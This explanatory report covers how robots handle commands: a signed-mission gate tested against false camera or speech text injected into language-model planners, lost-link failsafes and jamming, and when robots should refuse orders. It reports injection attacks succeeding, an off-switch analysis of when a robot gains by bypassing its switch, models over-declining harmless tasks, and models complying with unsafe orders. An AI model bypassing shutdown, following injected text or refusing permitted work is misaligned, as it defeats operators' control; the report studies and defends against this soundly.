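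The design can require a supervisor's approval for restricted areas and several signatures for hazardous work. It also keeps a tamper-evident log, which Nagaraja and colleagues found missing from their own design. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. Someone could still replace the whole log, so the system regularly signs the latest hash or stores it elsewhere.

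### What the 240 trials showed

Chepuri and Srivastava tested two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5 7B, against attacks that used false observations, such as camera text or a speech transcript, to change the destination, the object or some other part of the mission. Some attacks came from fixed templates. For the rest, a second model read the planner's last answer and revised the attack.

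| Planner | Attack | Trials in which it followed the deviation | Rejected by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

Claude Haiku, the more resistant planner, refused most of the fixed attacks, but all ten that substituted one object for another succeeded. The plant could reduce its risk by choosing a better model, but it couldn't predict which kind of attack would still work.

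The 109 rejections show that the program does what its designers intended on these attacks, but their number adds little evidence because a fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the same field is wrong. In a separate test, the safety gate alone stopped none of eleven hand-made attacks, but Chepuri and Srivastava had deliberately chosen attacks that it would let through.

There is much less evidence that the gate reliably accepts legitimate actions. It accepted all seven in the same test, but a gate that wrongly refused 35% of legitimate actions would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all seven. A plant would need to test the gate on hundreds of ordinary jobs to find out whether it is usable.

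All of this used symbolic actions in software. Chepuri and Srivastava haven't yet connected AuthGuard-R to a full simulator or to ROS 2, let alone a physical robot. They also haven't repeated the RoboPAIR and BadRobot attacks at full scale or properly compared the system with RoboGuard. Long missions, in which the robot must replan as conditions change, will probably be a harder test than a single wrong destination.

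### What the proofs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who controls the planner can't get an unauthorised action past the gate, except with negligible probability. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signature or find two missions with the same hash, and that the gate's software is correct. Someone who steals the operator's signing key can sign a new mission.

The gate also enforces any mistakes in the mission. In one early run, the mission left out the condition that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted a return that the attack had prompted. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. An operator in a hurry could do far more damage by authorising every room in the building, since the planner could then send the robot to any of them.

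The gate also needs an accurate position. If the robot's navigation reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, the gate can approve a delivery to the wrong room. A spoofed satellite signal could have the same effect outdoors. Signing the mission wouldn't help, because the mission and the planner would both be correct. The robot needs a second way to confirm its location, such as scanning a code fixed to the door, though an attacker could move the code.

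The hardest case is a true notice. If Station 101 has closed, a nurse would take the medicine to Station 103, but AuthGuard-R stops the robot from going there until the operator signs an updated mission. If nobody answers by 14:30, the medicine is late. A false notice can cause the same delay, so an attacker who can no longer redirect the robot may still be able to delay it.

Operators can reduce the delay by signing alternatives in advance. The hospital could name Station 103 as a backup, although a false notice could then send the robot there. Chepuri and Srivastava also allow a small set of emergency actions without a new signature, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe place or asking for help.

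A sensible rule for the plant's inspection robot is that signs can restrict its actions but never authorize new ones. Under this rule, a notice in the corridor could make the robot wait or turn back, delaying a gauge reading, but couldn't send it into the control room.

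## What a robot does when it cannot hear its operator

Operators often lose contact with a working robot for ordinary reasons, such as a chimney blocking the signal or the robot walking out of Wi-Fi range. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists other causes for drones, including the operator switching off the ground station or a wire coming loose. A jammer can also cut contact by flooding the link with radio noise. The robot detects only that messages have stopped arriving, so it has to respond without knowing whether the cause is ordinary or an attack.

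Whoever configures the robot chooses in advance what it does when it loses contact with its operator. If it is set to stop, anyone with a jammer can stop it, but if it is set to carry on, nobody can call it back while it is out of contact.

### Missed heartbeats

A ground station normally sends the drone a heartbeat message about once a second. The drone restarts a timer each time one arrives and treats the link as lost when the timer reaches a set limit. ArduPilot sets this limit to 5 seconds by default for ground vehicles, or about five missed heartbeats. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of 60 seconds for the company's long-range drones.

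Heartbeats from the ground station test only the link to the drone. If the drone's transmitter fails but its receiver still works, the operator sees a frozen picture while the drone flies on as normal.

The plant has to decide how long the drone should wait. At 15 metres a second, the chimney drone travels 15 metres during a 1-second timeout and 450 metres during a 30-second one. But a short timeout turns brief dropouts into aborted missions. Suppose, for illustration, that the link drops out ten times per flight, and that the dropouts vary randomly in length with an average of 2 seconds (an exponential distribution). The chance that at least one of them outlasts a timeout of T seconds is

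1 − (1 − e^(−T/2))^10

| Timeout | Distance at 15 m/s | Chance of an aborted mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 m | over 99.9% |
| 5 seconds | 75 m | 58% |
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 6.5% |
| 30 seconds | 450 m | about 3 in a million |

Given these numbers, 10 seconds is a reasonable compromise. Real dropouts are less regular, since a drone behind a steel chimney may be out of contact for as long as it stays there. The plant should measure its own dropouts before choosing a number.

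PX4 avoids part of the problem with two timers. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most failsafes first make the drone hold its position for a set delay, which gives the operator time to reconnect or intervene before the chosen action starts. With a 1-second timeout and a 9-second hold, the plant's drone would abort as rarely as with a 10-second timeout. It would travel 15 metres before reacting, then another v²/2a metres while stopping, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 22.5 metres, so the total is less than 40 metres instead of 150. However, the drone would pause about six times per flight.

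The distance a drone travels before the lost-link timeout ends matters most when a person is steering. According to PX4's documentation, a drone under manual control keeps following the last known stick position until the timeout ends. On a planned mission, the drone spends those seconds on a route that somebody has checked.

### Choosing a fallback

Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets a program give Spot a policy, which is a list of actions with a time for each. Every check-in from the program resets the policy's timer to zero. If the check-ins stop, the robot carries out each action when its time comes. Boston Dynamics gives this example:

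| Time since the last check-in | Action |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Record the event |
| 15 seconds | Begin AutoReturn, which takes the robot back along its recent path |
| 25 seconds | Shut off motor power |
| 60 seconds | Turn off the robot |

This example leaves only ten seconds for the walk back. Spot's top speed is about 1.6 metres a second, so it could cover at most 16 metres. A robot that lost contact 100 metres into a tunnel would probably still be in the tunnel when its motors shut off. A plant with long stretches of poor coverage would need to allow much more time before the shutoff.

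A policy can also let another controller take over the robot by marking the lease as stale. If the engineer's tablet dies, the control room can then acquire the lease without taking it by force. A program can tie its policy to its lease so that the robot deletes the policy when it issues a new lease. Otherwise, the old policy's timer, which only the tablet was set up to reset, could run out while the control room is driving the robot.

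Several programs can have policies on the robot at once, each with its own timer. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, the robot, the tablet and the Orbit fleet software have all used the service since version 4.1.0. If the policies are badly planned, the robot could therefore turn back because Orbit's server has lost contact, even though the engineer is standing beside it with a working tablet. The robot can also operate without any policy.

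PX4 ranks its responses by severity: do nothing, warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight, which can release a parachute. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it holds by circling. If two failures call for different responses, PX4 takes the more severe one. Suppose the plant chooses "return" for a lost handheld controller and "land" for a lost ground station. If both fail together, the drone lands where it is, which could be on a road. Both PX4 and ArduPilot also let the owner set the drone to ignore a lost link during a planned mission and finish the job alone.

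Stopping is harder for a robot with legs. Sabouri points out that an abrupt shutdown on stairs or a narrow ledge can make a four-legged robot fall, and cites research in which uncontrolled falls ended at about three times the impact speed of controlled descents, which means about nine times the energy. A safe stop depends on the ground and on which feet are touching it. Sabouri lists recovery methods that can account for these conditions during an attack as a high-priority research gap.

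### What aviation rules require

Aviation rules mostly let the maker or operator choose the fallback, as long as they plan one. EU product rules for several classes of small drone require a reliable and predictable way to regain the link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. Part 107, the US rules for small drones, makes pilots responsible for ensuring that a drone poses no undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. Pilots normally also have to keep the drone in sight, so they can see what it does after the link fails.

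The United States has no final rule yet for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* explains that operators would have to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly to handle a lost link, and get approval for the areas where they fly. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December 2026.

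The final lost-link requirements may differ from the proposal. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted in July that the substance of the final text was not public. Ryan also mentions a Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Those gaps matter more when the link fails, because the operator can no longer steer the drone out of the way.

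Some countries approve complex flights under a framework called SORA, which divides the airspace around a planned flight into nested volumes. The development version of PX4 has two geofences, or virtual boundaries, to match these volumes. A drone that crosses the inner one takes a mild action, such as holding its position, and one that crosses the outer one typically ends its flight. The geofences limit how far a drone can stray without a link to its operator, if it calculates its position correctly.

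Predictable behaviour helps air traffic controllers keep other aircraft away from a drone that has lost its link, but it also lets an attacker work out what the drone will do once jamming starts.

### Jamming as a way to steer

A Ukrainian army unit already exploits the way Russian drones respond to losing their signal. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed an officer from the unit with the call sign "Secret". Some drones fly on when they lose their signal, while others turn back to the last place where it was stable. The unit jams a drone of the second kind until it turns back, then stops jamming so that the drone comes forward again. By repeating this, the soldiers can keep the drone in one place until it runs out of fuel, without sending it any commands. This is the unit's own account, but the method follows directly from how such drones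 behave.

The trick depends on the drone resuming its mission as soon as the signal returns. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a fixed-wing drone that starts to return after a long loss of signal and does not switch back automatically when the signal recovers. Such a drone would avoid the loop, but one long burst of jamming could end its mission.

Every fallback gives a jammer something, though some give much less than others:

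| Fallback | What an attacker can gain by jamming |
|---|---|
| Stop or sit | A halted robot, perhaps in a doorway or within reach of a thief |
| Hover or circle | A drone that stays in place while its battery runs down |
| Land at once | A drone on the ground near the jammer |
| Return | An aborted mission, and possibly a trail to the operator |
| Continue the mission | No immediate effect, but the operator can't cancel the mission |
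| Pass to another controller | Little, unless the jammer also blocks the second controller's link |

The attacker may also be able to change which fallback the drone uses. PX4's return mode needs a valid position, so a jammer that blocks satellite navigation as well as the command link can disable it. The drone then tries to land, or simply descends if it has no position estimate at all. An owner who chose "return" to prevent theft could still lose the drone.

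Continuing the mission protects best against jamming, but it also means the operator can't correct a mistake in the mission. If a crane moves into the chimney drone's route after take-off, the engineer can't reroute the drone. An intruder who had already loaded a false mission would benefit from jamming, because the plant couldn't cancel the mission.

The plant's drone should probably hold its position for several seconds, then return along a route that someone has checked for obstacles, and turn round again only if the engineer orders it. The walking robot can go back to the last place with good coverage and sit down. A jammer could still make the plant lose a day's inspections, but that is less serious than having a drone that nobody can recall.

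### Cables and onboard guidance in Ukraine

An industrial plant can tolerate an aborted inspection, but an army that loses most of its drones to jamming has to modify its drones. Both sides in Ukraine have fitted some drones with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control without a radio link, and some with onboard guidance, which lets the drone finish an attack without the operator.

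A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that Russia's large-scale adoption of these drones in 2024 surprised Ukraine. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), the Ukrainian military received 374,000 of them through its procurement agency in 2025. By April 2026 it had already received at least 344,000 more, over 92% of the 2025 total.

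The share of all drones that now use a cable is harder to establish. In January 2026 a Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda that it was no more than 15% along the whole front. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September the share in Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70%. The two figures cover different forces, so they don't show that the army as a whole changed that fast. On the Russian side, one Ukrainian drone operator estimated in May that 90% of the drones attacking in one combat area in the Kharkiv region were fibre-optic (Gwara Media, 2026). Together, though, the reports leave little doubt that cable use is growing.

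The cable's spool can weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for batteries or explosives, and pilots told Ukrainska Pravda that the fibre often fails to unwind properly. Most Ukrainian units were flying 15 to 25 kilometres with the cable in January. Gwara Media reports that Russian cables have grown from 20 or 30 kilometres to 50. An enemy can also cut the cable, and Euromaidan Press (2025) mentions Russian soldiers who brought down a Ukrainian drone this way with scissors.

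Onboard guidance takes over when the pilot's signal fails, which often happens near the target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such drone, which the pilot flies through its camera. Once the pilot confirms a target, the drone locks on and the on-screen message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". It then flies to the locked point without further input. The pilot still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

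CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian companies sell this ability as a small module, with its own chip and sometimes a camera, that fits many kinds of drone. According to Trench Art, a site that covers the war, AI targeting reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

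The Hornet, one of the longer-range models, can fly more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The source's account doesn't establish how often the software chose a target by itself.

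Russia has also moved away from radio control. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says that jamming now protects Kyiv from Shahed attack drones that depend on GPS or radio control. Drones that guide themselves still get through, and he says they hit the city practically "at random". Beskrestnov has a reason to present the jamming as a success, and "at random" describes where the drones land, not what their software was aiming for. Even so, Kyiv's experience shows that relying on jamming is dangerous because it gives the attacker a reason to build drones that need neither an operator nor satellite signals.

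### The San Francisco power cut

A robot can also be left waiting when its link works but nobody is free to answer. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which affected nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that their choice is safe. On the day of a large power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights across the city. Many sent requests at once, which created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

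Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the waiting times, but invented figures show how quickly such a system can fail. If 20 people each need 20 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 60 a minute. At 40 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next request takes five minutes to reach a person.

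Stopping was sensible for each car by itself, and Fortune (2025) notes that developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop in uncertain situations. But some of the taxis were blocking one another, according to Stanford CIS, a technology research centre at Stanford's law school. Staff might have needed to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the remote help system handles each car separately.

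Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. The changes it listed did not include more staff to answer the cars' requests for confirmation. The main technical change was therefore to make the cars depend less on human confirmation.

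A self-driving car that can handle a four-way stop shouldn't need remote confirmation at every dark traffic light. But skipping confirmation removes a check in conditions the cars rarely meet, and more than 7,000 crossings in one day is limited evidence about rare accidents. Any company that relies on remote confirmation should test what happens when most of its fleet requests it within the same few minutes.

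### When the operator is impaired or deceived

An operator can also become unfit to command while the link still works, for instance if tampering with the headset's picture has made them sick. Sabouri argues that the robot should then take over, and sets four requirements for the transfer of control.

The transfer of control from operator to robot should happen in stages, with the robot taking more control as the operator's condition worsens. The robot might first slow down, then choose its own footholds, and only later stop following the operator's steering. The transfer should keep the robot stable, because a change of control halfway up a staircase could cause a fall. It should also resist attack, so that nobody can trigger it to take control away from the operator, and be reversible, so that the operator can take back control after recovering.

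Resisting attack is the hardest of these. The robot can verify a command by its signature, but it has no equivalent check for whether the operator is dizzy. It has to infer this from head movements, reaction times or similar signs, and much of that evidence comes from equipment that the attacker may have compromised. An attacker could fake the signs to remove a healthy operator and then exploit the less capable software that takes over, or hide them to keep a sick operator in control.

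The existing detectors are not ready for this. One that Sabouri cites had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91.1%, but its users were in virtual reality rather than driving robots. In another study, deliberately misleading inputs reduced detection accuracy by a factor of 4.65 for one type of model and 5.94 for another.

The last two requirements also conflict. If an operator can easily take back control, so can an intruder who has stolen the operator's credential. But if taking back control requires a second person's approval, a recovered operator may have to watch the robot do the wrong thing until that person responds. The plant could reduce the danger by restricting what the robot may do after a transfer. If the robot may only slow down, stop somewhere stable or retrace its steps, an attacker who triggers the transfer gains little more than a jammer would.

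A deceived operator is harder to detect than a sick one. If a false picture shows the engineer a clear floor where there is an open pit, the engineer will calmly order the robot forward, and a detector for sickness will find nothing wrong. The robot could still check the order against its own depth sensors, stop at the edge and report the drop. That report would give the engineer a reason to doubt the screen, unless the attacker controls that message too.

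## When a robot should refuse an authenticated order

Authentication and authorisation do not show that an order is lawful, sane or freely given. The right engineer, with a valid credential, could still send the robot towards an open pit because of a falsified picture, choose the wrong room when tired, or drive the robot into a colleague's ladder over a grudge. An intruder could threaten the engineer into giving an order, or steal the tablet and give one in the engineer's name.

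AuthGuard-R wouldn't stop any of these orders, because the harm comes from the signed mission itself. The robot can avoid the harm only by refusing an order that its rules require it to accept.

### Obey or refuse

Nobody has shown that a robot can judge harm as well as a trained engineer who knows the plant, which is a good reason to build robots that obey. Obedience also makes faults easier to find. If an obedient robot stands still after an order, something is broken, but a robot that is allowed to refuse could be standing still because of a refusal, a dead motor or an intruder. Responsibility is clearer too, since the person who gave the order answers for it. And people who notice a mistake can correct a robot that obeys them.

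That last argument assumes the person at the controls wants to correct the mistake, but a thief doesn't. We can hold someone responsible only after the injury, and if the credential was stolen, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Some harm also happens too quickly to correct. For example, bleach poured into acid gives off chlorine before anyone can reach a stop button. Telling a refusal from a malfunction is easier, because the robot can report and log its reason, although an intruder who controls the screen could fake the report.

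People accept limited refusal from simple machines. A lift, for example, ignores its buttons while its doors are open. It has one narrow reason to refuse and a reliable switch to detect it. A robot that refuses whenever it predicts harm gives attackers a new way to stop it, since a forged notice about a gas leak could keep it out of the pump house. It may also refuse when people most need it. If the engineer sends it into a smoke-filled pump house to look for a colleague, it may treat the order as a dangerous mistake. Worse, it could reject an order to shut down if it predicts that shutting down would cause harm.

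### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot in their model tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can switch itself off, take an action at once and so bypass the switch, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

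Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant's robot finds a shortcut across the casting floor. With probability 0.6, the shortcut is a good idea, worth +10 to the plant. With probability 0.4, the floor is slippery and the robot falls, worth −20. The engineer can tell whether the floor is slippery, but the robot can't.

| Robot's choice | Good short cut (0.6) | Bad short cut (0.4) | Expected value |
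|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to an impostor who always chooses wrongly | 0 | −20 | −8 |

Deferring to the engineer is worth 6 because the engineer's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot believes the action could be either good or bad. The robot then keeps its off switch because doing so serves its goal, and it needs no separate rule about obedience.

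Human error weakens this incentive but may not remove it. In the paper's simple model of error, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means worse judgement. With β = 10, the engineer would allow a good short cut 73% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time, and deferring would still be worth about 3.4. The incentive disappears when the robot is nearly certain and the person is unreliable. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

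The impostor in the table is an addition to the paper's game, to illustrate what a stolen credential does to the argument. If an impostor holds the switch with probability s, deferring is worth

6(1 − s) − 8s = 6 − 14s

The value of deferring falls to 0 at s = 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the robot does better by doing nothing, and acting at once is still worse, at −2. A more confident robot is more dangerous because it can gain by bypassing its switch. If the short cut were good with probability 0.9, acting at once would be worth 7 and deferring 9 − 11s, so the robot would gain by bypassing the switch once s passed 2/11, or about 18%. An attacker could then get the robot to bypass its switch just by convincing it that its real operator was an impostor.

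These thresholds shouldn't go into a real robot. Nobody can give it a reliable value for s. A real thief wouldn't always choose wrongly, and might let the robot work normally for weeks. The thief would also choose which orders to give, changing the chance that an action is harmful. The thresholds also depend heavily on the size of the possible loss. If the bad outcome were worth −2,000, deferring would lose its value at an s of about 0.7%.

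The original game is limited to a single decision in which the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

### When guessing preferences beats obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and can either obey or take a different action. The person's preferences are weights on features of each action, which for the plant might include speed and battery use. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders something other than the best action. The robot estimates the weights from past orders, then takes the action that scores highest under those estimates.

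The paper measures the robot's "autonomy advantage", the extra value it can expect over following each order literally. If the robot's model of the person is right and it makes the best possible use of the orders, this advantage is never negative, and it is zero only if the person never errs. The robot gains by inferring the person's preferences and overruling an order that doesn't fit the others, where an obedient robot would carry out the mistake. Worse orders increase the robot's eventual advantage but slow its learning.

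The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the engineer always sends the robot the long way round the furnace because heat damages its sensors, but the robot's model includes only speed and battery use. The robot will treat the detours as mistakes and take the short route. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than the blindly obedient one.

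The paper also describes how a robot can detect a bad model. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights that best explain the orders so far, and a robot that uses it will nearly always obey a person's first order. The robot can therefore obey every order for a trial period (ten orders in the simulations) and check whether it would have obeyed each one under this method if that order had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, that suggests its model is missing something, and it should keep obeying. With this check, robots that lacked features did better, and those with a complete model did just as well as before.

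Treating orders as evidence about a person's preferences assumes that the person and the robot share a goal. A thief's orders would count as evidence too, so the robot could gradually learn to serve the thief. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience until robots have better models of people. That seems right for honest mistakes, but malicious orders need another safeguard.

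### Aircraft that overruled their pilots, and one that didn't

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with stored terrain data and pulls the aircraft up just before a crash becomes unavoidable. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee pilot who lost consciousness from the g-forces of a turn or similar manoeuvre and survived because the system took over.

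Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably from an earlier count. It also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, the US Navy is about to install the system on two more types of aircraft.

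Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision, and Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it. The system's record is strong evidence for letting a machine intervene when the human can't act and the danger is easy to measure, but much weaker evidence for letting it intervene when the pilot is awake and disagrees.

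Software on the Boeing 737 MAX overrode pilots who were right, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull up. They could interrupt it with a switch, but it started again five seconds later, and Boeing hadn't described it in the manual that the first crew used. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

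On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The autopilot carried out an authorised pilot's commands. The cockpit door also worked as designed. Airlines had reinforced these doors to keep attackers out after the hijackings of September 2001, and someone inside could block the emergency entry code, so the captain could not get back in.

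A collision-avoidance system with a pilot override wouldn't have saved that flight, because the co-pilot was awake and could have used the override. A system without an override might have saved it, but would have left pilots unable to intervene when a sensor gave a false reading, as happened on the 737 MAX. European regulators instead recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, and later let airlines decide whether to do so.

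No single rule about whether the pilot or the computer should have final control works for an unconscious pilot, a broken sensor and a murderous co-pilot, and the computer may be unable to tell which it faces. The plant's walking robot has an easier task because it can usually refuse an order by standing still. An aircraft has to keep flying, so refusing one course means choosing another.

### Robots that refuse, and how easily they give in

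Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a refusal mechanism for Nao, a small humanoid. Before accepting an order, the robot should check whether it knows how to carry the order out, is physically able to, and can do so now given its other goals. It should also check whether it owes obedience to this person, which resembles authorisation, and whether the action itself would break a rule. In their logic, the robot adopts a goal if someone it owes obedience to wants that goal achieved and no rule permits refusal. One rule lets the robot refuse any action that might harm a person or robot.

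In the demonstration, a person told the robot to walk forward when it was near the edge of a table. Its sonar found no surface ahead, so it refused and gave the reason. It refused again because walking forward was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted the promise and walked off the edge. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* confirms that the person did catch it, but the robot had no way to check beforehand whether the person would, and a liar could have made the same promise.

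Many robots that run on language models don't refuse dangerous orders in the first place. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot's gripper and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text, but none when it controlled the physical robot.

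Some models failed to recognise the objects. Others named an object correctly but didn't work out the danger, and in the 174 burner trials where a model complied, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. Medical robots may have similar problems. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models in simulation on 270 harmful instructions, and the models complied 54.4% of the time on average.

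*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examines orders that sound harmless but are dangerous because of something in the scene. In one of the eleven tasks, a colleague asks the robot to mix a buffer solution from two bottles that actually contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Across six models, the share of episodes that ended in the hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the model controlled a simulated arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted.

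When a model refused, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Models reversed 10% of their refusals in the chat settings and 22% when they controlled the robot step by step. Most of the models that gave in did so after the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 robot-control episodes but gave in to pushback in another 54. The two GPT models never gave in in 1,131 episodes.

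The GPT models' firmness had a cost. Alt also ran versions of ten tasks in which the robot could do the job safely, for instance by putting a knife on a clear strip of worktop instead of in a child's toy box. These are the results when the models controlled the robot:

| Model | Unsafe action | Safe completion | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
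| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

The GPT models also left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, although some of those failures came from the simulator. A plant that chose a planner only for its low rate of unsafe actions would pick one that often stops for no good reason.

The two studies disagree about the leading closed models. Alt found no measurable increase in their unsafe actions under robot control, while every model that Sun and colleagues tested refused less often once it controlled a robot. Both studies included GPT-6 Astra, but they used different tasks, controls and measures, so the cause of the disagreement isn't clear. Trouble recognising objects can't fully explain the lower refusal rate, because refusals stayed at 18% in simulation even when Sun and colleagues told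 the models what the objects were. For now, a plant should test a planner on the robot it will control rather than rely on how it answers questions.

### Designs between the extremes

Fixed physical limits don't require the robot to judge its operator. A cap on speed or gripping force restricts a thief as much as the engineer, especially if it sits in hardware that an administrator's password can't change. But such limits cover only dangers the designers foresaw and the robot can measure. A force limit would soften a collision with a worker but wouldn't stop the robot from pouring bleach into acid. A limit that depends on a single sensor could also fail, as MCAS did.

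Asking for confirmation takes a few seconds and catches slips, such as the wrong room, but a thief or a malicious engineer will simply confirm. Alt suggests that an override should explicitly acknowledge the specific hazard, and that designers should set rules for who may give one. The engineer would then have to confirm that the second bottle holds acid, rather than just say "it's fine". For the most serious orders, the robot could also require a second person's approval. Coercion needs a different safeguard, perhaps a second PIN that appears to work normally but alerts the control room, as some burglar alarms have.

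A robot can also refuse to act without resisting shutdown. In the off-switch game, the plant's payoff is 0 if the robot refuses and does nothing, but the plant risks a payoff of −20 if the robot bypasses the switch. People can recover from a mistaken refusal by doing the job themselves, but they may not get the chance to correct a robot that has disabled its switch.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models takes a similar position. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code as a guide for development from 2027.

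Even a harmless-looking power to refuse has to be accurate. Suppose the robot in the short-cut example gets a check that blocks nine in ten harmful actions but also one in ten good ones. If the real operator never errs, deferring with this check is worth

5.4(1 − s) − 0.8s = 5.4 − 6.2s

This beats 6 − 14s only when s is above about 7.7%. With a 2% chance of an impostor, the plant would be better off without the check. If the harmful outcome were worth −2,000, the threshold would fall below 0.1%. The plant should therefore have the robot refuse only when the harm would be severe and the robot can detect it reliably, and let the engineer risk a scratched leg or a wasted trip. By the same reasoning, armed robots have a much stronger reason to refuse an unlawful order.

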